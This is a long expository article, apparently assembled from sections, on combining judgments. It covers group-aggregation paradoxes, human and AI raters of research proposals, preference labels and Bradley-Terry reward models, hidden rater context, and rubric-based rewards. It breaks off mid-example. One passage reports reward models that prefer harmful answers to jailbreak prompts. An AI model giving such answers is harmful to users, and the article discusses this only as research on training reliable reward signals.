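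Systematicity is the easiest requirement to give up in grading. It requires treating "the answer is accurate" the same way as "the answer is accurate and complete", although graders regard the first statement as a reason for or against the second. Pooling reasons drops this requirement by giving the criteria priority. List and Pettit point out that a group may disagree about which statements should have priority, but a grading form usually settles that in advance.

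Giving up anonymity has a bigger drawback. According to List's review, a later theorem shows that if a group drops anonymity but keeps the other requirements, the only possible method is a dictatorship, in which one person's judgments always become the group's. A committee could instead let its chair decide only when a paradox arises, but this breaks systematicity as well as anonymity.

Groups can avoid the problem without changing their voting method if their disagreements follow a pattern that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. This means the raters can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Graders who differ only in strictness fit this pattern. The most lenient might find an answer accurate and complete, the middle one accurate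 but incomplete, and the strictest neither. Majority voting then gives the middle grader's judgments, which are consistent. In the paradox, the second and third graders can't be ranked by strictness, because each is stricter than the other on one criterion.

A group can also leave some questions open by accepting a statement only when more than two-thirds of its members do. It can then never accept all three clashing statements, because at least one member would have to contradict themselves by accepting all three. With three graders, this threshold requires unanimity. In the example, they would reach no decision on accuracy, completeness or the verdict, and somebody would have to look at the answer again.

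### Which method is right more often

A supervisor can't learn from the theorem which result to trust. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared how well the two procedures find the correct verdict, assuming there is one. They started from the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Their example is a university department voting on whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research.

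In a shorter version of the paper, *Democracy and Argument*, they give formulas that also fit the three graders. Suppose each grader judges each criterion correctly with probability p = 0.7, and that mistakes are independent across graders and criteria. The chance that a majority is right about one criterion is

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the answer is accurate and complete, pooling reasons gives the right verdict when the majority is right about both qualities, which has a probability of M², or 61%. A single grader passes the answer with probability p², or 49%. Pooling verdicts passes it when at least two of the three graders do, which also has a probability of about 49%.

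Now suppose the answer is accurate but incomplete. Pooling reasons goes wrong if the majority mistakenly calls it complete and correctly calls it accurate, which has a probability of 0.216 × 0.784, or 17%. A single grader makes the same mistake with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, but pooling verdicts goes wrong only if two or more graders make it, which has a probability of 11%.

| What is true of the answer | Right verdict | Pooled reasons are right | Pooled verdicts are right |
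|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Pass | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | Fail | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Fail | 95% | 98% |

Pooling verdicts is stricter than pooling reasons, so it does better on bad answers and worse on good ones. Which method is better overall depends on how many answers deserve to pass. If each criterion holds for half of all answers, independently of the other, both methods are right 81% of the time. If each holds for 80% of answers, pooling reasons is right 70% of the time and pooling verdicts 63%. If each holds for only 20%, pooling verdicts is right 93% of the time and pooling reasons 90%. But only 4% of answers then deserve to pass, so a supervisor could be right 96% of the time by failing every answer without reading any. The choice of method should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, a question that Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open.

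They find that pooling reasons is usually more accurate, though pooling verdicts can be more accurate when the group is small, the raters are not very reliable and few cases meet the standard. Adding raters can make pooled verdicts worse. A rater who is right 70% of the time about each of two criteria passes a good answer only 49% of the time, so adding such raters makes the majority more likely to fail it. With 101 of them, pooled verdicts would be right about a good answer only 42% of the time, while pooled reasons would almost always be right. Adding raters helps only if each is right about each criterion more than about 71% of the time, because only then does each pass a good answer more than half the time.

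Pooled verdicts are sometimes right about bad answers by luck. A grader who mistakes an inaccurate but complete answer for an accurate but incomplete one will still fail it. Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that pooling reasons is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. In the example, it does so 61% of the time whatever the answer is like, compared with 49% for pooling verdicts. When an answer is neither accurate nor complete, pooled verdicts fail it 98% of the time, but most graders recognize both faults in only half of all such cases. This matters if someone has to use the graders' comments to fix the answer.

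In this model, the verdicts add no information to the votes on the criteria, even in the cases where pooling verdicts works better. The two methods conflict only when each criterion wins by two votes to one and the two majorities share only one grader. If half of all answers meet each criterion, a criterion that wins two to one has a 70% chance of holding. The chance that both hold is then 49%, whether or not the same two graders cast the favorable votes. Passing the answer is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and the supervisor can work this out from the votes on the criteria alone. Pooling reasons makes this mistake because it treats a narrow majority as certain. A higher threshold for the criteria would correct it without using the verdicts.

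### When graders don't follow the stated rule

The model assumes that each grader's verdict follows from their own judgments about accuracy and completeness. This could fail in a university department if members ignore teaching and vote on research alone, or if they add private concerns. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention both possibilities and ask whether pooling reasons would then become more accurate, but don't answer the question.

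Whether to pool verdicts or reasons depends on what unstated concerns affected the verdicts. Suppose two of three graders mark an essay as accurate and complete but fail it because they know another student wrote it. Pooling verdicts rightly fails the essay, but pooling reasons passes it because the form has no question about who wrote it. The forms would look the same if the two graders had failed the essay because they disliked the student's politics, and then pooling reasons would give the better result.

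Having several raters helps separate concerns that the criteria miss from momentary noise. If several graders fail an essay that their own judgments on each criterion suggest should pass, a bad mood is unlikely to be the cause, and the supervisor has good reason to ask them why. Their agreement could still reflect a shared prejudice.

Graders may also agree about the answer but apply different rules. Suppose all three find it accurate but incomplete, and two of them think accuracy is enough. The answer passes if the supervisor pools verdicts, but fails if the supervisor pools reasons and applies the official rule, which also requires completeness. The choice of method therefore determines whether the priorities come from whichever graders happen to get the answer or from whoever wrote the rule.

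Three further complications affect the comparison:

- **General impressions.** If a grader's overall impression colors both criterion judgments, as with the students who judged a teacher's accent by how much they liked him, the two methods become more alike. In the extreme case, each grader is either right about both criteria or wrong about both. Both methods then pass a good answer 78% of the time.
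- **Tactical voting.** A grader who finds an answer complete but inaccurate may suspect that the others will find it both accurate and complete. Under pooled reasons, the grader could try to block it by also marking it incomplete. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that pooling verdicts gives nobody a reason to do this.
- **The wording of the criteria.** Suppose an answer needs support from either a study or an official guideline. One grader accepts only the study, another accepts only the guideline, and the third accepts neither. A form with one question about support gets two votes in favor. A form that asks separately about the study and the guideline gets a majority against each, so the answer fails.

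Pooling verdicts avoids this last problem, which Bovens and Rabinowicz describe as an instability in pooling reasons, because the result of pooling reasons depends on how finely someone has divided the question.

### Discussing reasons before pooling scores

Raters can also tell one another their reasons and then revise their scores. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used this approach to build a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had no way to check which proposals were best, so they measured quality by whether other researchers agreed.

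An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them judged each proposal. They gave it three scores from 1 to 5:

- a high-level score for the problem, the research question and the intended result
- an approach score for the proposed method
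- an overall score, where 1 meant a typical language-model idea and 5 meant one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher

Raters could also write notes, and they reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each research question. Their instructions suggested averaging the two part scores to get the overall score, but they could give more weight to whichever part mattered more in that area of research.

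The four researchers first worked alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
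|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53% for all the original preferences to 68% for confident preferences after discussion. Discussion raised agreement only where researchers were confident, not overall. The 68% comes from just 65 comparisons and is the best result in the table, so luck probably accounts for some of the rise. Confidence still seems worth recording, because otherwise the useful judgments would have been lost among many that were little better than guesses.

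The size of the difference between scores was also informative. Among confident preferences after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at least two points. The higher figure is based on only 19 comparisons, but a larger set of pairs from different research questions showed a similar rise, from 64% to 79%. Baig and colleagues could not have selected these pairs if they had recorded only which proposal each researcher preferred.

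Baig and colleagues also tested whether the researchers needed to talk at all. They took the confident scores from before the discussion and averaged each one with the partner's score. These averages agreed with the other pair 57% of the time, no better than the 59% for the confident scores alone and lower than the 68% after discussion. They conclude that discussion added something the separate scores did not contain. The averages produced only 44 usable comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive, but the result makes sense given what the researchers disagreed about.

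Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, classify the main cause of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Valuing or weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
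| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the research question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

If one researcher has misread a proposal or doesn't know about earlier work, a better-informed colleague can correct the mistake in a sentence, whereas averaging their scores only dilutes it. Discussion is less likely to settle disagreements about how much each strength or weakness should count. In one case, a researcher favored a proposal about detecting attacks on AI models because it was a simple and necessary first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons and kept their rankings, although she softened her preference to a near tie.

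The 21% for weighing is probably an upper limit on the disagreement caused by different aggregation rules, because the category also covers researchers who valued the importance, tractability or novelty of a particular proposal differently. That may be a disagreement about the proposal itself. All these shares are approximate because a model did the classifying.

### AI models on the same proposals

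Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in the final test. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion, and that researcher's preference became the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

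Fable 5 did best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, with 60% accuracy at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models scored close to chance, the lowest at about 41%, even though they included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

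The models did poorly partly because they used a different rule from the researchers. The instructions told everyone to ignore how well a proposal answered its research question, because all the proposals did so adequately, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points.

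Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own (−0.22 to 0.12). The models' ratings on individual criteria therefore contained information about the researchers' preferences that their overall choices did not reflect.

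The comparison with human researchers is slightly unequal, because the researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models judged alone. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone on each set of 15 and another 60 minutes discussing them. Forming a considered opinion on a four-month research project could easily take longer. Agreement between hurried experts may partly reflect shared first impressions, and a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. Baig and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their reviewers found model-written proposals comparable to human ones after up to 30 minutes of reading, which they attribute partly to the short review time.

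Models look much stronger when quality is measured by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts research problems to solve by designing experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The score depended on what the experiments achieved, so no rater had to approve the plan. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power to match the best human attempt (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't show that the researchers in *TASTE* chose the wrong proposals. *TasteVal* gives everyone a fixed problem, whereas much of the disagreement in *TASTE* was about which problems were worth working on.

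## What a pairwise preference label keeps and loses

Much of the data that developers use to train language models on human opinion records only which of two responses a rater preferred. *TASTE* scored every proposal, so Baig and colleagues could pick out the pairs whose scores were far apart.

To choose between two responses, the rater has to weigh everything that matters about both, such as a factual error in one against a rambling explanation in the other. The resulting label holds at most one bit of information, and less if the choice was predictable. If we could predict the choice with 90% confidence, the label holds about 0.47 bits.

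Criterion labels keep much more information than a preference label. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test set with six yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Each response has 64 possible sets of labels, so a pair has 4,096, which a preference label sorts into two groups. Anyone with the criterion labels and their weights can calculate both totals and see which response wins, but someone who knows only the winner can't work out the labels.

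Two judges can agree on a preference but disagree about the reasons for it. In a small audit, Xie and colleagues compared human judgments with GPT-4o's. The two matched on 90.9% of the criterion decisions, weighted by importance, and on 96.0% of the preferences in 50 pairs. Testing only preferences would have missed some of the model's disagreements with people.

### From labels to a reward model

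Developers usually turn these labels into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

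To build a reward model, developers take a language model and add a layer that reads its internal state at the end of a response and outputs one number. They then train it on pairs, using the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, 1.31 if one point below, and 3.05 if three points below. Training reduces the average loss, mostly by correcting the pairs the model gets badly wrong.

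Only differences between rewards count in this formula, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the result. A reward on its own therefore doesn't show whether a response is good. The reward model trained in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) produced rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

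A single label also omits how much better the chosen response was. With many labels, the reward model can estimate the difference from how often raters disagree, provided they disagree less as the difference grows. But if everyone prefers A, the labels are the same whether A is slightly better or far better.

Wang and colleagues recorded the strength of each preference as 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). Multiplying the loss by this number raised the model's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses. Requiring a wider gap in rewards for stronger preferences brought no improvement. They also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the gain of about one point is modest evidence that using preference strength helps.

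### How much a comparison reveals about one criterion

Suppose a developer wants a model to write more original stories. A judge could compare two stories on originality alone or decide which is better overall. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) that an overall comparison reveals far less about originality.

Let Δ be how much more original the first story is than the second, and let β measure how reliably a judge's choices follow the gaps between stories. A judge who considers only originality prefers the first story with probability σ(βΔ). A judge who considers overall quality prefers it with probability σ(β(αΔ + Z)), where α is the weight of originality and Z is the weighted gap on all the other criteria.

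Fisher information measures how much an outcome tells us about an unknown quantity such as Δ. Doubling it halves the number of comparisons we need for the same precision. For a choice with probability p, it equals (p′)² / (p(1 − p)), where p′ is how fast p changes with Δ. This gives

| Comparison | Information about Δ |
|---|---|
| Originality only | β² × p(1 − p) |
| Overall | α² × β² × p(1 − p) |

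with p standing for the probability in that row. Suppose there are five equally weighted criteria, β is 1 and the stories are evenly matched on all of them. The originality comparison then carries 0.25 units of information about originality, and the overall comparison carries 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01. The developer would need 25 overall comparisons to learn as much about originality as from one dedicated comparison.

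In practice, the advantage on each criterion is smaller, fivefold for the same number of comparisons, because a judge needs five dedicated comparisons to cover all five criteria. If the developer already knows the weights and only wants to know the overall gap, dedicated comparisons have no advantage. Five overall comparisons carry 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 units of information about the overall gap. One comparison on each criterion leaves a variance of at least 4 in each gap, so the variance of their weighted sum is at least 5 × 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. That is equivalent to at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 units.

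The result can reverse when the stories are not evenly matched. Suppose originality has half the weight, the first story is far more original (Δ = 3), and the second is enough better in other ways to make the overall choice a toss-up. The originality judge will pick the first story 95% of the time. Because this choice is so predictable, it reveals little about the exact size of the gap in originality. It provides only 0.045 units of information, compared with 0.0625 for the overall choice.

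Motwani and colleagues call their analysis informal. They treat Z as fixed, which favors the overall comparison, because in practice the developer sees only the verdict and can't tell how much of it came from originality. But they also assume the judge is equally reliable in both tasks. If β were half as large for judging originality alone, the 25-fold advantage would shrink to about sixfold.

The judge must also ignore everything except originality, which people find hard. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Their overall impression probably affected their answers about particular faults.

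The training experiments only partly test the argument. Motwani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories and the judge compared every pair. In the full method, the judge compared the stories separately on each criterion, and the list of criteria grew by one every 100 training steps until it reached 13. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, preferred a trained model's stories to the original model's.

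| What the judge gave | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for single stories | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Choices between two stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Replacing scores with choices raised the win rate by 12 to 18 points. Adding criteria one by one made a small difference, which could be due to chance because each test used 40 pairs of stories. The results therefore support comparing stories more strongly than they support comparing them one criterion at a time.

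Comparisons helped less on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. With criteria added one by one, the model improved by 14.6% with comparisons and 13.4% with scores. Motwani and colleagues point out that many medical criteria are easy to check, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. A judge can score these consistently without seeing a second answer.

### What an overall choice reveals about weights

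A comparison on a single criterion can't show how much that criterion matters. Suppose story A is one point more original than story B, and B is two points more coherent. Separate comparisons will find A more original and B more coherent, however much the reader values each quality. If the reader prefers A overall, and these are the only two criteria, with weight w on originality and 1 − w on coherence, then w > 2(1 − w), so w is above two-thirds. This inference requires knowing both the gap on each criterion and the overall choice. Choices between other pairs could narrow the range further.

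Motwani and colleagues set their weights by hand. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so by the end of training, originality counts for 50% and each of the other 12 criteria for about 4%. They chose this scheme to help the model learn new criteria without forgetting old ones, not to estimate what readers want.

They still needed overall judgments to find out when training on a criterion had begun to make the stories worse. In a preliminary experiment, they trained models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

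### Labels from raters with different priorities

An overall choice reveals how the rater weighs different qualities, but developers usually pool labels from many people without telling the reward model who gave each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's priorities, expertise and mood.

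A reward model fitted to pooled labels with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can represent any ranking.

In this invented example, experts and beginners each supply half of the labels for four answers. Experts give depth a weight of 0.9 and simplicity a weight of 0.1, while beginners reverse these weights. Everyone picks whichever answer they value more.

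| Answer | Depth | Simplicity | Value to experts | Value to beginners | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Simple | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Mediocre | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Poor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | −0.53 |

The mediocre answer gets the highest reward. It always beats the poor answer, and it beats each of the others half the time because each has one group that dislikes it. Yet each group values the mediocre answer only a third as much as its own favorite. A chatbot trained on this reward would give everyone mediocre answers.

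The labels would be identical if the third answer had scored 8 for both depth and simplicity, which would make it an excellent compromise with the highest average value. A developer with only the labels couldn't tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank responses by their average value, even with unlimited data.

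Ratings would distinguish the two cases. If both groups used the scale in the same way, a model fitted to their ratings would learn each answer's average value. A developer shouldn't always want that, because a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average, but an average can also protect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid program for low-income students. Pooled comparisons therefore teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the students who need this information lose far more than the others gain.

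Hidden context can distort a reward model's ranking of responses when raters differ in ways that affect some responses more than others. If it only adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every response, the model still ranks them correctly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated the problem using labels that Anthropic published in 2022. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on ordinary requests and on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

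| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the model prefers the harmful answer | Ordinary requests where it picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pooled, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a reward model to predict a range of values for each response instead of one number, then ranked responses by the bottom of the range. This penalizes responses that would score well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness. The pooled labels were inconsistent enough to show that something was missing, though the method can't identify what.

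### Ratings and comparisons from real raters

Ratings keep information about how good a response is, but only if raters use the scale consistently. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise comparisons for the same 500 pairs of responses. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 7, and a separate group of 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The ratings and the comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

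This figure makes the conflict look worse than it was. In most of these cases, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and they picked opposite winners for only 14.2% of the pairs. People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one worker's comparisons matched the combined view of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half a match, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, the ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time. The format may still have had some effect, because the 63% figure compares the combined views of three workers on each side, which should have raised agreement.

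An AI rater gives a cleaner test because the same model can do both the rating and the comparing, so differences between people can't explain any disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, judged about 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and comparisons differed on 58% of them. When both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time.

The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared responses with an older OpenAI model's answers, randomly picked responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings-based model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-based model won 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-based model gained 5.0 points over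 random picks and the comparison-based model gained 4.3, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage.

The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response in a pair for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which response they preferred and how strongly. They could not call the two equal. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference.

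Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons detect finer differences than a five-point scale. They are probably right, but annotators also had instructions to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Some of the consistent preferences may reflect this rule rather than a difference the annotators cared about.

Training on both kinds of data worked slightly better than training on either alone. Accuracy on RewardBench was 93.0% with helpfulness ratings, 92.7% with preferences, and 93.7% with ratings first and then preferences.

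Before training, Wang and colleagues removed outlying annotations, pairs with widely scattered preferences, and pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Such cleaning removes careless labels, but it also removes the pairs that would reveal a difference in priorities if two groups of annotators had opposite ones.

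### Faults that overall judgments underweight

If raters don't check a response for a fault, their overall judgment can't reflect it. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 responses on a scale from 1 to 5 and another group to mark ten types of error in them. They fitted a weighted sum of the errors to the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request's content lowered ratings much less.

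Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which can take research to find. Agreement between workers was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. The lower agreement on factual errors could explain part of their low weight, because unreliable marks shrink a fitted weight. Workers who missed an error when looking for it would also have missed it when giving an overall rating.

Raters may also have mistaken confidence for quality. Across 1,500 responses that models wrote in different tones, the ratings correlated at 0.68 with a third group's judgments of how assertive the responses were. This doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. But when Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 responses themselves, they found that crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in others. Asking the same workers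 for itemized reasons would not have removed this bias, because it affected their error marks too.

These were pointwise ratings of models from 2023, but raters choosing between two responses face the same temptation to skip fact-checking. To prevent this, HelpSteer2 ranked correctness second only to following instructions in its guidelines and told annotators to search the internet when unsure.

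### Preferences with written reasons

The HelpSteer2 annotators also explained their preferences in writing, usually in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify the topics in each explanation, and it found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3% and length in 23.6%. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humor.

This shows what annotators thought worth writing down, which may differ from what influenced them. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second response may have come from a stronger model more often. Or, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, annotators may have favored the last option because of its position, without mentioning position as a reason.

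The explanations did not help a model predict preferences. Wang and colleagues trained one model to compare two responses in writing before naming the better one, and another to name the better one without explaining why.

| Training target | All of RewardBench | Difficult chat | Reasoning (math and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and preference | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| Preference only | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

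The results suggest that the model can learn why one response is better more effectively from the responses themselves than from people's explanations. The explanations gave a small advantage on difficult chat questions, the category most like the training data, but the largest disadvantage on math and code. The data covered only about 6,600 pairs, and annotators had little guidance on writing explanations, so a larger or more structured collection could give a different result.

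This experiment tests whether reasons help predict other preferences once the responses and the preference label are known. The reasons could still help improve a response, because a preference label doesn't show what to change.

### Training on the words

Five months later, some of the same researchers used written feedback to revise responses. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from a pool of more than 7,000 annotators on 81,642 responses. Annotators had to begin each comment by stating how helpful the response was, from "not" to "perfectly", and then explain why in up to 250 words. Other annotators rewrote 14,461 of the responses to address the feedback.

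For each response, Wang and colleagues kept the comments of the three annotators whose verdicts agreed most closely. They wanted three comments rather than one because people who give the same verdict may notice different problems. Averaging the ratings would have hidden these differences, but an editor could use the three comments to fix all the problems.

They then trained one model to write feedback and another to edit responses. With a third model writing the first drafts, the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an AI judge. The drafting model had scored 85.0 on its own in the HelpSteer2 work. The written feedback may account for only part of this gain, because the full system also produced many drafts, comments and edits for each request.

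Written feedback also helps only if the editor follows it. Early in the project, some annotators ignored the comments and made whatever changes they thought were needed, often cutting text. An editing model trained on the good examples often returned the original response unchanged. Wang and colleagues had to train it further with preference labels on pairs of good and bad edits to teach it to act on the feedback.

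The benefit of a written critique is clearest when a numerical reward gives no guidance. In GRPO, a common training method, a model makes several attempts at a task and learns to favor those with above-average rewards. If every attempt fails and gets a reward of zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. A critique that points out the mistake can still lead to a correct second attempt.

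*Critique-GRPO* (2025) builds on this idea by having the model revise its answers in response to critiques and training it on both the first attempts and the revisions. In its experiments, models that had stopped improving with numerical rewards could solve some of their remaining problems after reading a critique. *GEPA* (2025) leaves the model unchanged. Another language model reads a record of what went wrong, including any error messages, and rewrites the instructions in the prompt. In its tests, this often beat GRPO with far fewer attempts.

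In Motwani and colleagues' 2026 method, a judge compares stories using a written description of a criterion, but the model in training receives only a win rate, with no explanation of why a story lost. *Critique-GRPO* and *GEPA* also pass on the explanation, though both still rely on scores to determine whether a revision was an improvement.

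## Rubric grading: adding up criteria or asking for one number

Written explanations can show a model how to improve an answer, but training needs a number to distinguish better answers from worse ones. For tasks without a single right answer, developers often get this number by giving an AI judge a rubric. The judge can grade each criterion separately, with a formula combining the grades into a total, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall score.

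### Two ways to turn a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call the first method explicit aggregation and the second implicit aggregation. For a rubric with k criteria, the explicit reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. The implicit reward is

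reward = f(prompt, answer, rubric with weights)

where f is the judge itself, which rates the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1. An implicit reward can also reflect influences that the separate verdicts miss, including how the criteria interact and the judge's overall biases.

Gunjal and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each prompt, stronger OpenAI models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer, and labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. For explicit aggregation, the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Implicit aggregation did best overall in tests of medicine and science. The researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune. They chose their weights by hand, so a better set might have narrowed the gap.

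The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each one, with positive points for what an answer should do and negative points for what it should avoid. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion that applies to it, divided by the positive points available. This is explicit aggregation, so the test should have favored the model trained that way.

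A rubric helps even when the judge gives only one number. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9% if the judge had no rubric and 32.0% if it had one. The score rose to 35.9% when the models that wrote the rubrics were given reference answers. Some of this gain may come from training the model to cover a list of points, which HealthBench rewards. But the gain also fits Kahneman's experience in the Israeli army, where interviewers' final impressions became useful when they rated six traits first.

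### How easy criteria outweigh the critical one

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The invented rubric below uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights.

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids suggesting aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
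| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions regular feeding | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| *Explicit reward* | | 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

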